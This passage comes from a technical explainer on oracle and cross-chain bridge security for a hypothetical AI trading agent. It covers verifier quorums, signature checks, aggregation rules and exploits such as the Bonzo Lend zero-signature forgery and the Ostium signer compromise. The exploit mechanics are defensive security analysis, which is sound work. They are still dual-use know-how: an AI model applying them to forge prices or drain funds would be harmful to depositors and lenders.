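| 2 | 2 | 0 | No decision | No decision |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Accepts the lie | No decision |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Accepts the lie | No decision |

The third row resembles what happened to LayerZero's verifier. Under the majority rule, the two corrupted nodes return the same answer, and the agent sees a unanimous result. Even one corrupted node is enough if the other three are offline. Under the fixed rule, two matching answers aren't enough, so the attacker would have to corrupt a third node. Taking honest nodes offline doesn't help.

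The fixed rule makes the agent stop more often. If each node is offline 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the four will be offline together for about five hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single provider with the same record. A deliberate outage is the larger danger, because an attacker who can flood two nodes with traffic can stop the agent from reading its health factor just as the price of ETH is falling.

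### The argument over responsibility

In its April statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO. It said that it had always recommended using several verifiers, that it had told KelpDAO so, and that a second independent verifier would have rejected the forged message.

KelpDAO replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* that KelpDAO published a longer rebuttal in May, with screenshots that appeared to show a LayerZero employee approving the setting. KelpDAO also cited public data showing that about 47 percent of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts used a single verifier. According to Unchained, KelpDAO said the two companies had discussed the setting in eight meetings over two and a half years. KelpDAO also said that LayerZero's verifier had signed two more forged transactions,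 worth over $100 million, which failed only because KelpDAO had paused its contracts.

LayerZero denied that the setting was a default. In a statement carried by Cryptonewz (2026), a spokesperson said that almost all of its defaults used several verifiers, and that any single verifier shown in a template was a dummy that rejects every message until the developer chooses real ones. The spokesperson said KelpDAO had started with more than one verifier and then "manually downgraded". The May report also describes a change from two required verifiers to one.

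These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. KelpDAO could have made the change itself with LayerZero's approval, and the 47 percent figure shows that the setting was common, not that it was the default. On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologized for its poor communication and wrote that it had "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and that it had not checked what the verifier was securing. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) calls this admission a significant concession after the April statement.

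Either company could have prevented the theft on its own. KelpDAO could have required a second verifier that read from different nodes, and LayerZero could have refused to sign unless an outside provider confirmed the message. Outside reviewers were unlikely to catch the problem. Runtime Verification notes that the setting fell outside the scope of a smart contract audit, and LayerZero's spokesperson said its bug bounty didn't cover it either.

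### What LayerZero changed

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone. This policy would have stopped the theft, but an application can still rely on a single verifier run by somebody else. LayerZero also said it would raise its defaults to at least three required verifiers.

The change that most directly addresses the cause is a new quorum, which requires the verifier to get agreement from several independent nodes with different providers, hosting companies and locations. How well this works depends on what happens when some nodes go offline, and the May report doesn't specify how many must agree or whether that number stays fixed. The old quorum may have been only one node, in which case a single false answer could have deceived the verifier. Coin360 reports that KelpDAO cited a Chainalysis review that found this default.

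LayerZero also said in May that it was developing an alarm for cases where the verifier's view of a blockchain differs from what independent observers see. That would address the failure of its monitoring, because the alarm would check the data the verifier actually received. A second version of the verifier's software, also in development, would protect against bugs in the first, but both would sign the same forged message if they read from the same altered nodes. LayerZero has also rebuilt its cloud systems and now gives its developers only short-lived access. These two changes make another break-in less likely, but they don't change what the verifier does when its nodes return false data.

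Before using a bridge, the owner of the example agent can check the number of verifiers on the ledger. Ahmadvand and colleagues point out that anyone could have seen KelpDAO's setting before the theft. The ledger doesn't show which nodes a verifier reads or what it does when they fail, so the owner has to ask the operator. If the operator won't answer, the owner should treat the bridge as having a single source.

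## Checking that a report is authentic

A digital signature lets the agent accept a price report from a node it doesn't trust, because a node that changes the price can't produce a matching signature. The agent still relies on the software that checks the signature and on the signers to guard their keys, and in 2026 attackers got past both safeguards.

### The checks, in order

Each signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a report, the signer hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but forging it without the private key is infeasible.

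Suppose the example agent uses a feed with seven signers and requires signatures from five of them. Each report names the feed (ETH/USD) and the network it is for, and gives a price, the time of the observation and a sequence number that rises with every report. The agent checks a report in six steps:

1. It checks that every field is filled in and that every signature has a valid form. This excludes blank and malformed values, which can make the later arithmetic meaningless.
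2. It looks up each signer's public key in a list it already holds. This excludes strangers, since anyone can create a key and sign a price with it.
3. It hashes the report and checks each signature against the hash and the signer's key. This excludes reports that somebody altered after signing.
4. It counts the different signers. This excludes a forger with four stolen keys, or with one signature copied five times.
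5. It checks that the feed, units and network are the ones it wanted. This excludes genuine reports in the wrong place, such as a Bitcoin price offered as the price of ETH.
6. It compares the time with its own clock, and the sequence number with that of the last report it accepted. This excludes replays, which are genuine reports that someone sends again later.

A single missing check can be enough to lose funds. According to Move Maverick's *Price manipulation*, in October 2025 the oracle of Typus Finance, a trading service, lacked the line of code that checks who is sending a price, so any address could set one. The list of authorized signers also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can add their own keys.

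A signature covers only the fields in the signed hash. BlockSec's *~$7.04M Lost* (2026) describes a $1.3 million theft from GiddyDefi, whose signatures left out the token and the amount, so an old signature still matched after someone changed them. OpenZeppelin describes a fix for a similar gap in software that controls accounts. Signers now sign a hash that also covers the rules for approving the request, so replacing those rules makes the signatures invalid.

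Replays matter most when prices move fast. If ETH falls from $2,500 to $1,900 in an hour, a borrower may want a lending contract to accept the genuine report from before the fall. A limit of 60 seconds on a report's age prevents this. But if the price moves from $2,500 to $2,450 within those 60 seconds, whoever delivers the reports can still choose the one that suits them. A shorter limit leaves them less choice but rejects more honestly delivered reports when the network is slow. Bridge messages need a stricter rule that the agent counts each message only once. Otherwise, an agent that receives the same message about 200,000 stablecoins twice could count 400,000.

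The threshold is a compromise too. If a report requires five of seven signatures, an attacker needs five keys to forge one but can stop the feed by disabling three signers.

### Bonzo Lend and the signature made of zeros

Early on 11 July 2026 UTC, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth about $3, in Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network. Twelve minutes later, the attacker submitted a price for SAUCE that was roughly a trillion times too high. Within 18 seconds, they had borrowed 6.63 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a version of Hedera's own currency. In a preliminary report, Bonzo put the loss at about $9.05 million, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026). Someone else borrowed another $1 million while the false price was in effect and told Bonzo they intended to return it.

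The price came through Supra, an oracle that lets anyone submit a price if it carries the signature of one of Supra's committees. Supra uses BLS signatures, which can merge the approval of many signers into one signature. A simplified version of the check is

signature × base = hash of the report × public key

Suppose the base is 2 and the committee's private key is 7. The public key is the private key times the base, or 14. To sign a report whose hash is 5, the committee multiplies 5 by 7 and gets 35. The check passes because 35 × 2 and 5 × 14 are both 70. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the private key by dividing 14 by 2. Real BLS signatures instead use points on a curve chosen so that nobody can feasibly do the equivalent of that division.

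If the signature and the public key are both zero, the two sides of the equation are equal whatever the report contains. An attacker can't normally choose the public key, but QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) explains how this one got a zero key. The attacker's report gave committee number 2, which was outside the range Supra had set up. Supra's verifier looked up the number instead of rejecting it, and got a public key of all zeros. It passed this key and the attacker's zero signature to a function built into Hedera, which correctly found that the equation held.

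The fault was in the verification code, and nobody stole a key. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) notes that the built-in function only tests the equation, so the verifier must reject zeros before calling it. Supra has since added a test for zeros, along with checks that the committee exists and that the values are valid points on the curve. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* quotes Supra's conclusion that the test for zeros "alone would have prevented this attack." Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said the flawed code had been publicly visible for two years. He suspects that an attacker used AI to find the flaw, but that is only a theory.

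Trail of Bits' *State divergence enables unauthorized access* (2026) describes the same mistake in a system unrelated to prices. The system checked who could administer a token by comparing two numbers, but both were zero for an attacker who had done nothing, so the check always passed. The paper concludes that a permission check must fail when everything is still at its default value. An owner can test for this by sending a verifier an empty signature from a committee that doesn't exist.

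People who had lent USDC through Bonzo were exposed even though the price of USDC was correct. Another oracle network, Chainlink, also supplied that price, while the price of SAUCE came from Supra alone. The example agent is exposed in the same way, because anyone who can borrow against a worthless token with a forged price can borrow the ETH that the agent deposited in its lending contract. The agent's owner therefore has to check how the contract verifies the price of every token it accepts as collateral. The light client from the previous section would not have detected the false price, because that price really was on the ledger.

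### Ostium and the valid signature on a false price

Ostium is an exchange where traders bet on prices with leverage, and a shared vault pays the winners. On 15 July 2026 its contracts accepted a price of $5,000 for Bitcoin, according to defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*. Halborn (2026) explains that the attacker could open a bet at the artificially low price and close it at the market price. The attacker made a profit of about 898 USDC in a test with 100 USDC, then repeated the trade with larger sums and took 23.75 million USDC from the vault in about five minutes.

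The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) describes the post-mortem Ostium published on 29 July. Ostium found that someone had gained unauthorised access to its off-chain systems and submitted false prices through channels its contracts already recognised. It found no evidence that the contracts' code was flawed or that the shared accounts that govern the exchange had been compromised.

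QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) traced the transactions and found that the false reports carried a valid signature from an authorised signer's address. Halborn attributes the theft to a compromised private key. The attacker may instead have made Ostium's own system sign the prices without copying the key, which would look the same on the ledger. Either would be a failure of key custody, because an outsider gained the power to sign.

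Accepting a single signature made the failure much worse. In the example feed, the attacker would have needed four more keys. This requirement would have helped only if the signers kept their keys in separate systems and checked prices independently, unlike the two signers in the KelpDAO theft. Ostium's contracts also didn't limit how far a signed price could be from the market price. Such a limit is a form of anomaly detection.

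Neither company's bug bounty covered the part that failed. Halborn notes that Ostium's bounty excluded the component that handles price reports, and Bonzo's excluded contracts the company didn't own, such as Supra's verifier. An agent's owner should check whether a service's audit or bounty covers the components that prices pass through.

### Hydration and the layer under the contract

Hydration, a lending and trading service on its own blockchain, lost about 1,421 ETH, worth $2.23 million, on 3 December 2026. According to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a network that carries signed messages between blockchains. Antipov's *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги* (2026) reports that the update raised the price of a token called SPY to $2 billion. The attacker then borrowed against the token.

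Hydration blamed Frontier, the software that lets its blockchain run contracts written for Ethereum. EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026) relays Hydration's statement after the attack that it had upgraded Frontier to fix the problem. A contract that checks signatures depends on functions in this kind of software. If one of them returns a wrong result, the contract can accept a forgery even when it follows every step correctly. By Hydration's account, the fault was in code that verification relied on, not in key custody or configuration, though the technical findings are still preliminary.

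The attacker's loans were much larger than the loss. An automatic limit on withdrawals trapped some of the money, and Hydration used about $4.91 million of it to repay the loans, according to Antipov. The final loss could still change, since Hydration has also reported that an ethical hacker returned some of the funds, but not how much.

### Proving what a website displayed

Most websites don't sign the figures they publish. If the example agent visits one itself, TLS, the web's encryption protocol, protects it well enough. The site's certificate shows whose server is answering, and the encryption prevents anyone from changing the page on the way. But the agent can't use its record of the visit to convince anyone else. TLS gives the visitor and the server the same secret keys, so a visitor could fabricate a page that passes the same checks.

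This is a problem when someone else has to fetch the data. Suppose the issuer of the agent's stablecoin claims to have $100 million in a bank. The agent can't log in to the issuer's account, and a recording of the issuer's session with the bank's website would prove nothing.

TLSNotary, a project that began in 2013, solves this by involving a second party, the notary. In its current design, the issuer and the notary connect to the bank's server as what appears to be one ordinary visitor, and each holds only part of the visitor's secret keys. They use multi-party computation to calculate with the combined keys without revealing their parts to each other. When the encrypted page arrives, the issuer must commit to its contents before learning enough about the keys to fabricate a different page. The notary signs the commitment, and the issuer can then show the agent the line with the balance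 while hiding the rest.

DECO, which researchers at Cornell published in 2020, splits the keys in a similar way and adds zero-knowledge proofs. These let the issuer prove that the balance is above $100 million without revealing the exact figure. Some later systems, such as Reclaim Protocol, avoid most of the joint calculation by sending the encrypted traffic through the notary, which records what the bank sent. This is faster, but it fails if the issuer can intercept the connection between the notary and the bank, because the issuer knows the keys and could then answer in the bank's place.

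In all these designs, the agent has to trust that the notary isn't helping the issuer. A dishonest notary could give the issuer its part of the keys or sign a page that never existed. The agent's owner can remove this risk by running the notary, but a lending contract can't take part in a web session, so it has to rely on somebody's signature. The contract should apply the same six checks to the notary's report as to any other. The agent also has to trust the bank's website and the companies that issue certificates to websites.

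Proofs that a contract can check also depend on cryptography that may weaken. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warn that BN254, a curve many zero-knowledge proofs use, "should now be treated as insecure". The foundation says that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are unaffected. Supra's verifier on Hedera calls a pairing function that uses the same curve. The researchers haven't explained the weakness, so it isn't clear whether it would also let someone forge signatures. Until they do, an owner should find out which curve a proof or feed depends on, and avoid relying on BN254 alone for large sums.

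### Secure hardware

Another approach is to fetch the page on a machine that nobody, including its owner, can easily interfere with. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor can also produce an attestation, a statement of which program is running in the enclave, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell presented in 2016, was an early oracle of this kind. Its program ran in an enclave on an Intel processor. When a contract requested data, the program opened a TLS connection to a website, checked the certificate, extracted the data and signed it with a key that stayed inside the enclave. Users could check the attestation once to confirm that the key belonged to the published program. After that, the contract only had to check an ordinary signature.

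Using an enclave removes the need for a notary and is much faster than multi-party computation, but the agent must trust the processor's manufacturer and design, the program in the enclave, and the website. The machine's operator can't easily change a report but can delay or withhold it, so the agent still needs to check the report's age.

University researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that physical access to a server can defeat this protection. They placed a small device between the processor and its memory, where it could observe or redirect the encrypted data. The equipment cost less than about $1,000. In some of the attacks, they extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave and have that computer sign any price. Manufacturers generally respond that they did not design their products to withstand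 an attacker who can open the machine.

For an oracle, that attacker could be the operator, whom the enclave is supposed to keep out. Secure hardware still helps against someone who breaks in over the internet, as at Ostium, but only if the enclave also obtains the prices itself. An enclave that signs whatever another server sends it would have signed the $5,000 too. To guard against a dishonest operator, the owner can require signatures from enclaves that different companies run in different buildings, so that tampering with one machine isn't enough.

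### What the signer knew

Honest signers can still pass on a wrong price, as with the frozen exchange described earlier. In that case, a report from all seven signers of the example feed would meet every check, including the one on its age, because the signers had read the exchange's price only a few seconds earlier.

A web proof has the same limit. The stablecoin issuer can prove that the bank's website displayed a balance of $100 million, but if the bank made an error, the proof reproduces it. A correct balance can also mislead the agent. The issuer could have borrowed $40 million on Monday, produced the proof on Tuesday and repaid the loan on Wednesday. To detect such problems, the agent needs information that doesn't come from the same exchange or bank page.

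## Combining reports from several sources

If the example agent reads prices from seven exchanges and one freezes, the frozen price stands out once the others have moved. The agent will still act on a false price if enough of the seven are wrong. How many that takes depends on how it combines the prices and on whether the exchanges could all go wrong for the same reason.

### Four rules applied to seven prices

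Suppose the agent gets these prices of ETH from seven exchanges, along with each exchange's share of the trading:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,500 | $2,503 | $2,497 | $2,501 | $2,499 | $2,506 | $2,494 |
| Share of trading | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The mean is the sum of the prices divided by seven. The median is the fourth price when the agent sorts them from lowest to highest. A trimmed mean leaves out some prices at each end, here one, and averages the rest. For a weighted median, the agent adds up the shares of trading in the same order, starting from the lowest price, and takes the price at which the total reaches half.

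All four rules give $2,500. An attacker then takes over exchanges G, F, E and D, smallest first, and makes each report $1,600.

| False reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| One | $2,372 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Three | $2,114 | $2,140 | $2,497 | $2,500 |
| Four | $1,986 | $1,959 | $1,600 | $2,500 |

With three false reports, an agent that uses the mean computes a health factor of 1.13 and repays debt unnecessarily, while one that uses the median gets a price that is off by $3. With four, the median is the worst of the rules because it equals the attacker's price.

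A rule's breakdown point is the share of reports an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of seven prices it is one in seven, since a single report of $17.5 million would raise the result to about $2.5 million. The trimmed mean breaks down at two in seven and the median at four in seven. Dropping more prices at each end makes the trimmed mean more robust, until only the median is left.

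The weighted median weights each exchange's price by its share of trading. The attacker's exchanges, D, E, F and G, have 30 percent of trading, which isn't enough to control the result. But A and B have 60 percent, so taking over those two would bring the weighted median down to $1,600 and leave the ordinary median at $2,497. The better choice depends on which exchanges are easier to corrupt. RedStone, a company that runs an oracle, gives the example of one exchange that trades $100 million of ETH a day and four that trade about $10,000 each. If the four small ones report less than $1,900 and the large one reports $2,000, the ordinary median is below $1,900. Weighting by volume fixes this if the small exchanges can't inflate the volumes they publish.

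### What the median guarantees

If fewer than half of the reports are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest prices. With seven reports, at most three are false, so at least one of the four lowest is honest. The median is the highest of those four, so it can't be below the lowest honest price. By the same reasoning, at least one of the four highest reports is honest, so the median can't be above the highest honest price.

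An attacker can still choose where in that range the result falls. In the example, three low reports moved the median to $2,497, the lowest price among the four honest exchanges. If the market were falling fast and one honest exchange were already at $2,400, the same three reports could lower the median to that price. The guarantee is therefore weakest when prices are moving quickly, which is also when the agent's health factor matters most.

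Taking the median can also discard correct reports. If ETH has just fallen to $1,900 and only three of the seven exchanges report the drop, the median stays near $2,500. Caldarelli points out that averages over time have the same problem, since they reduce the effect of outliers, which aren't necessarily wrong.

Using the median also reduces precision somewhat. If honest errors follow a normal distribution and there are many sources, the median of all the reports is only about as precise as the mean of 64 percent of them. For a price that controls $1 million, that loss is small compared with letting one false report move the result without limit.

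### When more than two-thirds must be honest

In the discussion so far, the agent has received all seven reports. Reporters who must agree on one price among themselves face a harder problem, because they can't tell whether a silent reporter is dishonest or just slow.

Suppose that up to three of seven reporters are dishonest. Those three may never answer, so the group has to be able to finish with four reports. But if three honest reporters are slow, the four reports that arrive first could include all three false ones, and then the median is false. If no more than two are dishonest, the group can wait for five reports, and at least three of those are honest. In general, a group of n reporters with up to f dishonest ones can wait for n − f reports, f of which may be false. Honest reports are a majority only if

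n − f > 2f, which means n > 3f

so more than two-thirds of the reporters must be honest.

The same threshold stops the group from approving two different prices. Dishonest reporters might tell some of the others that the price is $2,500 and the rest that it is $1,600. If approval takes five of the seven reporters, any two groups of five share at least three reporters. With only two dishonest reporters, at least one of those three is honest and won't approve both prices.

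In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this limit on 12 small robots that had to agree on the colour of an object. The robots staked tokens on their reports, and a decision needed deposits worth two-thirds of the total that all the robots together could stake at once. With a higher threshold, attackers holding less than a third of that total could block every decision by staying silent. They could force a false decision if the threshold were lower, because they need only a majority of the deposits counted. At a threshold of one half, 26 percent of the total would be enough. In trials with up to four attacking robots, the swarm rejected every proposal that came from the attackers' observations.

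Some systems need only a simple majority of honest reporters because they make stronger assumptions. If every honest message is sure to arrive within two seconds, a reporter who stays silent for longer must be faulty. The group can then collect all the honest reports, and four honest reporters out of seven are enough for a correct median. Reporters must also sign their messages so that others can prove when someone has sent two different prices. The timing assumption fails if an attacker can delay messages.

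Publishing the reports on a blockchain also prevents anyone from sending different reports to different members. MakerDAO's *median detailed documentation* describes a contract that takes a list of signed prices, sorted from lowest to highest, and picks the middle one. The blockchain's validators agree on a single list, so the two-thirds requirement applies to them instead. But the contract still has to receive enough reports. The *DORA Whitepaper* of Supra, the oracle in the Bonzo Lend theft, explains that a median is safe with 2f + 1 reports, where f is the number of reporters that may be dishonest. If f is three, the contract needs all seven reports, so any one reporter could stop the feed by not reporting.

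A third assumption is that honest prices are close together. Suppose the contract accepts any four reports that lie within $10 of each other. At most three of the four are false, so at least one is honest, and their average is within $10 of an honest price. The contract doesn't need the other three reports. Supra's *Data Feeds* describes a step like this, in which the nodes' prices must form a close cluster before the network averages them. When the market moves so fast that honest reports differ by more than $10, the contract gets no price.

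### Chainlink's three layers

Chainlink's standard price feeds combine prices three times. According to Chainlink (2020), data vendors first collect prices from exchanges, give busier exchanges more weight and try to filter out fake trading volume. Each node operator then takes the median of several vendors' prices. Finally, the network takes the median of the nodes' answers once enough of them have responded (14 of 21 in the article's example). Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* still describes these three layers.

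The nodes produce each report with a protocol called Offchain Reporting, which Chainlink's *Data Feeds Architecture* lists among the current methods in 2026. A temporary leader node collects signed prices from the others and sends them the resulting report to check. According to Chainlink's *Offchain Reporting*, a contract on the blockchain checks the signatures on the finished report and publishes the median.

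*Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty. The largest network the software supports has 31 nodes, so it can tolerate 10 faulty ones. The leader needs 21 prices, at least 11 of which are honest, so the median stays within the range of the honest prices. The report needs 11 signatures, so at least one honest node must have signed it. If further honest nodes crash, the network may stop publishing, but it won't publish a false price. The example agent would then see a price that has stopped changing, so it has to check the time on each report.

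Combining prices in layers lowers the breakdown point. Suppose seven nodes each report the median of three vendors' prices, no two nodes share a vendor, and the final price is the median of the seven reports. To make a node report a false price, an attacker must corrupt two of its three vendors, and to control the final price, the attacker must do this to four nodes. That takes 8 false prices out of 21, while a single median of all 21 would take 11. If all seven nodes use the same three vendors, an attacker needs to corrupt only two vendors to control the final price, even if every node is honest.

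Chainlink's *Data Sources* lists at least three vendors for its standard crypto prices, but only one for a class of feeds for thinly traded tokens. Chainlink warns that any error by the single provider can pass into the feed, and says it can class such feeds as having high or very high pricing risk. It also warns that a thinly traded token's price may jump back and forth between two values when vendors disagree. A median can do this when the sources are split almost evenly, because one source changing sides moves the result from one group's price to the other's. An owner who sees this pattern knows that the sources disagree about the token's price, even if every report has valid signatures.

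### Pyth's confidence intervals

Pyth, another oracle network, collects prices directly from exchanges and trading firms. Each publisher submits a price and a confidence interval, such as $2,500 plus or minus $2. In Pyth's published method, every publisher gets three votes, one at its price and one at each end of its interval. The median of all the votes becomes the network's price. Pyth then measures the distances from this median to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the votes, and uses the larger one as the network's confidence interval.

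Suppose three publishers report $2,499 ± 2, $2,501 ± 1 and $2,500 ± 2. Their nine votes run from $2,497 to $2,502, and the network publishes $2,500 ± 1. If the third publisher reports $2,600 ± 5 instead, the median moves only to $2,501, but the 75th percentile rises to $2,595, so the network publishes $2,501 ± 94. A plain median would not have shown the agent that the publishers disagreed.

*Medium Findings*, MoveMaverick's collection of audit results, includes a 2022 finding by the security firm OtterSec that ignoring a price with a wide interval is safer than using it. The agent can also check whether the disagreement affects what it should do. At the low end of the interval, $2,407, its health factor would be 1.28, still above the level of 1.2 where it has to repay debt, so it doesn't need to know which publisher is right.

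An attacker needs about half of the votes to choose the median price, but little more than a quarter to widen the interval by moving one of its percentiles. If the agent stops whenever the interval is wide, an attacker with the smaller share can stop it. The interval also measures only how much the publishers differ, so it will be narrow if all of them copy the same wrong price from one exchange.

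### How many independent sources there are

The breakdown points above all assume that an attacker has to corrupt the sources one at a time. But sources often share vendors, exchanges or software, and this overlap is the main weakness of every rule for combining them.

Statisticians measure how closely two sources' errors move together with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose n sources are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r. If each source's error has a variance of v, the variance of their mean is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The mean of k independent sources has a variance of v ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as accurate:

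effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent sources (10 ÷ 5.5). If each one is typically off by $10, the mean of ten independent sources would be off by about $3, but the mean of these ten is off by more than $7. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred count as 1.98 and the total can never exceed two. Three sources with a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5, which is more than the hundred.

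Language models' judgments of the same evidence can be highly correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a measurement in which ten models making forecasts for a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that is a correlation of about 0.68. The paper also cites a simulated market where models that read the same misleading commentary made the same pricing mistakes, and where more capable models behaved more alike. If the example agent asks ten models whether a report of a bridge hack is true and nine say yes, the agent may have little more evidence than one model's opinion.

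An owner can estimate r by recording, over several months, how far each source's reports differ from the prices at which the agent's own trades went through. These prices are a better reference than the group's median because they come from outside the group. The median doesn't work because an error that all the sources share would never appear.

Even a careful estimate of the correlation between sources' errors can mislead, because it describes ordinary days. Seven websites may round their prices differently and update at different moments, so their small errors look unrelated for months. But if all seven take their prices from one exchange, they will all report wrong prices when somebody manipulates it. The formula can identify sources that add little, but a low correlation isn't evidence that an attacker would have to corrupt the sources separately. To judge that, the owner needs the list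 of dependencies described earlier.

### Failures that more sources can't prevent

Suppose each of the agent's sources gives a false price on 1 percent of days, and the agent takes the median. If the failures were independent, at least two of three sources would fail on about 0.03 percent of days. With seven sources, at least four would have to fail on the same day, which would happen about once in 8,000 years.

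Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from something all the sources share, such as a data vendor. Engineers call this a common cause. The chance of a false median on any day is then

chance of the common cause + chance of enough separate failures

The common cause strikes on 0.1 percent of days, and each source fails separately on another 0.9 percent.

| Number of sources | Days with a false median, no common cause | Days with a false median, with a common cause |
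|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.1% |

Adding more sources can never bring the last column below 0.1 percent, or about one day in three years. To lower that floor, the owner has to remove the shared dependency or make it fail less often. Replacing one of the seven sources isn't enough, because the other six still depend on the same vendor. With a median of seven sources, no more than three should depend on the same vendor, exchange, key or piece of software.

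An error in one oracle can affect everyone who uses it. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) relays a report by Vesu, a lending service on the Starknet rollup, that the Pragma oracle briefly supplied wrong prices on 4 September 2026. Liquidators closed 47 loans in several of Vesu's pools, involving about $3 million of collateral. A borrower who had spread loans across those pools to reduce risk could have lost collateral in all of them at once.

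Chainlink's networks also have common causes of failure. Every feed has an owner account that can replace the contract that publishes the median. Chainlink explains that several people must sign to use this account, and that the company needs this power to react to problems such as faulty data. Anyone who gained enough of those signatures could replace the contract without corrupting any nodes. Breidenbach and colleagues also note that their limit of one-third doesn't cover a software error that takes down all the nodes at once. The nodes all run the same protocol, so having many operators doesn't protect against such an error.

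### The $3.5 million loan from Nostra

Thirteen days after Vesu's liquidations, Pragma supplied the false price behind another loss. Nostra, also a lending service on Starknet, announced on 17 September 2026 that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million in six currencies, using Nostra's own token, NSTR, as collateral at an inflated price. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, less than a sixth of the loan.

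Rekt's account of the attack combines findings from several security firms and an independent researcher called Sprunky. GoPlus Security found that the attacker had bought NSTR in March and August. The attacker then created a new pool for trading NSTR against SolvBTC, a token that represents Bitcoin, and deposited about 1.5 SolvBTC and no NSTR, away from the market price. GeckoTerminal, a website that tracks prices in such pools, appears to have started using the new pool as a reference for NSTR. The pool held so little that one small purchase raised its NSTR price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

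Pragma received the false price from GeckoTerminal 10 minutes and 40 seconds after a correct one from AVNU, a service that finds the best route for trades on Starknet. It combined the two. Sprunky calculated that the price Nostra used for the loan was about 8,306 times the real one, and that the NSTR behind the loan was really worth roughly $421. The second figure is the loan divided by 8,306, so it leaves out the extra collateral a lender normally requires.

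The size of the error suggests how Pragma combined the prices. With an even number of values, the usual median is the average of the two in the middle, as Wolfram shows in its documentation. The median of two values is therefore just their mean, and one false report is enough to move it without limit. If the real price is 1 and the false one is x, then

(1 + x) ÷ 2 = 8,306, so x = 16,611

The false price must have been about 16,600 times the real one. The $99 price in the pool is consistent with this, because dividing it by 16,611 gives a real NSTR price of about 0.6 cents, which is indeed a fraction of a cent. If Pragma had passed on the false price without averaging it, $99 would have been 8,306 times the real price, and NSTR would have been worth 1.2 cents.

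Pragma's documented method also fits. According to a programming tutorial by RareSkills, Pragma first takes the median of all the reports about each source, such as GeckoTerminal, and then combines the sources. The second step can use a median, a mean or another method, and the median is the default in Pragma's published developer library. In a post about its feed for a different token, Pragma listed both GeckoTerminal and AVNU among its inputs and counted each website it read as one source. This stops ten copies of GeckoTerminal's price from outweighing the other sources, but it doesn't help when GeckoTerminal is one of only two. According to the tutorial, Pragma excludes a price far from the others, but with two prices there is no majority to show which one is the outlier.

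Asymmetric Research, a security firm, notes that Pragma also offers prices weighted by trading volume. A weighted average would have reduced the error but not removed it. Even if the new pool had received only a thousandth of the weight, a price 16,611 times too high would have made the average more than 17 times too high.

A third source with a correct price would have been enough, because the median of three would have been one of the two correct prices. Pragma's reply to a contract includes the number of sources it used, so a lending contract can refuse any price based on fewer than three. The developer has to add that check, and the sample contract in RareSkills' tutorial reads only the price. A limit on the gap between sources would also have worked. A contract can't tell which of two prices is wrong when they differ by a factor of 16,600, but it can refuse to lend until they agree.

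Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. If so, Nostra kept accepting NSTR as collateral despite the warning. Pragma, however, still published the average of two conflicting prices. Nostra also had reason for caution from March 2025, when it stopped lending against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and admitted that it had no backup source.

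After the loan in September, Nostra paused everything, including withdrawals, so people who had deposited ETH or stablecoins and never held NSTR could not take their money out. When Rekt published its account on 23 September, the pause was still in force and Nostra had not released the post-mortem it had promised.

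## Prices taken from markets that someone has moved

The attacker in the Nostra theft created the pool that produced the false price. Somebody with enough money can also move the price in an established market, and comparing sources may not reveal it. Suppose an attacker buys enough of a small token to double its price on the exchange where most of it trades. Other traders profit by buying the token where it is still cheap and selling it on that exchange (arbitrage), and their buying raises the price in the other markets too. Seven websites may then accurately report similar prices that are far above what the token will fetch once the attacker stops buying.

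Arbitrage also works against the attacker, because traders who sell at the inflated price push it back down. How far the price moves and how long it stays there depend on how much the attacker can spend and how much others are ready to sell.

### The arithmetic of moving a pool

Suppose an automated market maker holds 1,000,000 USDC and 1,000,000 tokens. If x is the number of tokens and y the amount of USDC, the pricing rule described earlier keeps their product the same, ignoring fees:

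x × y = k

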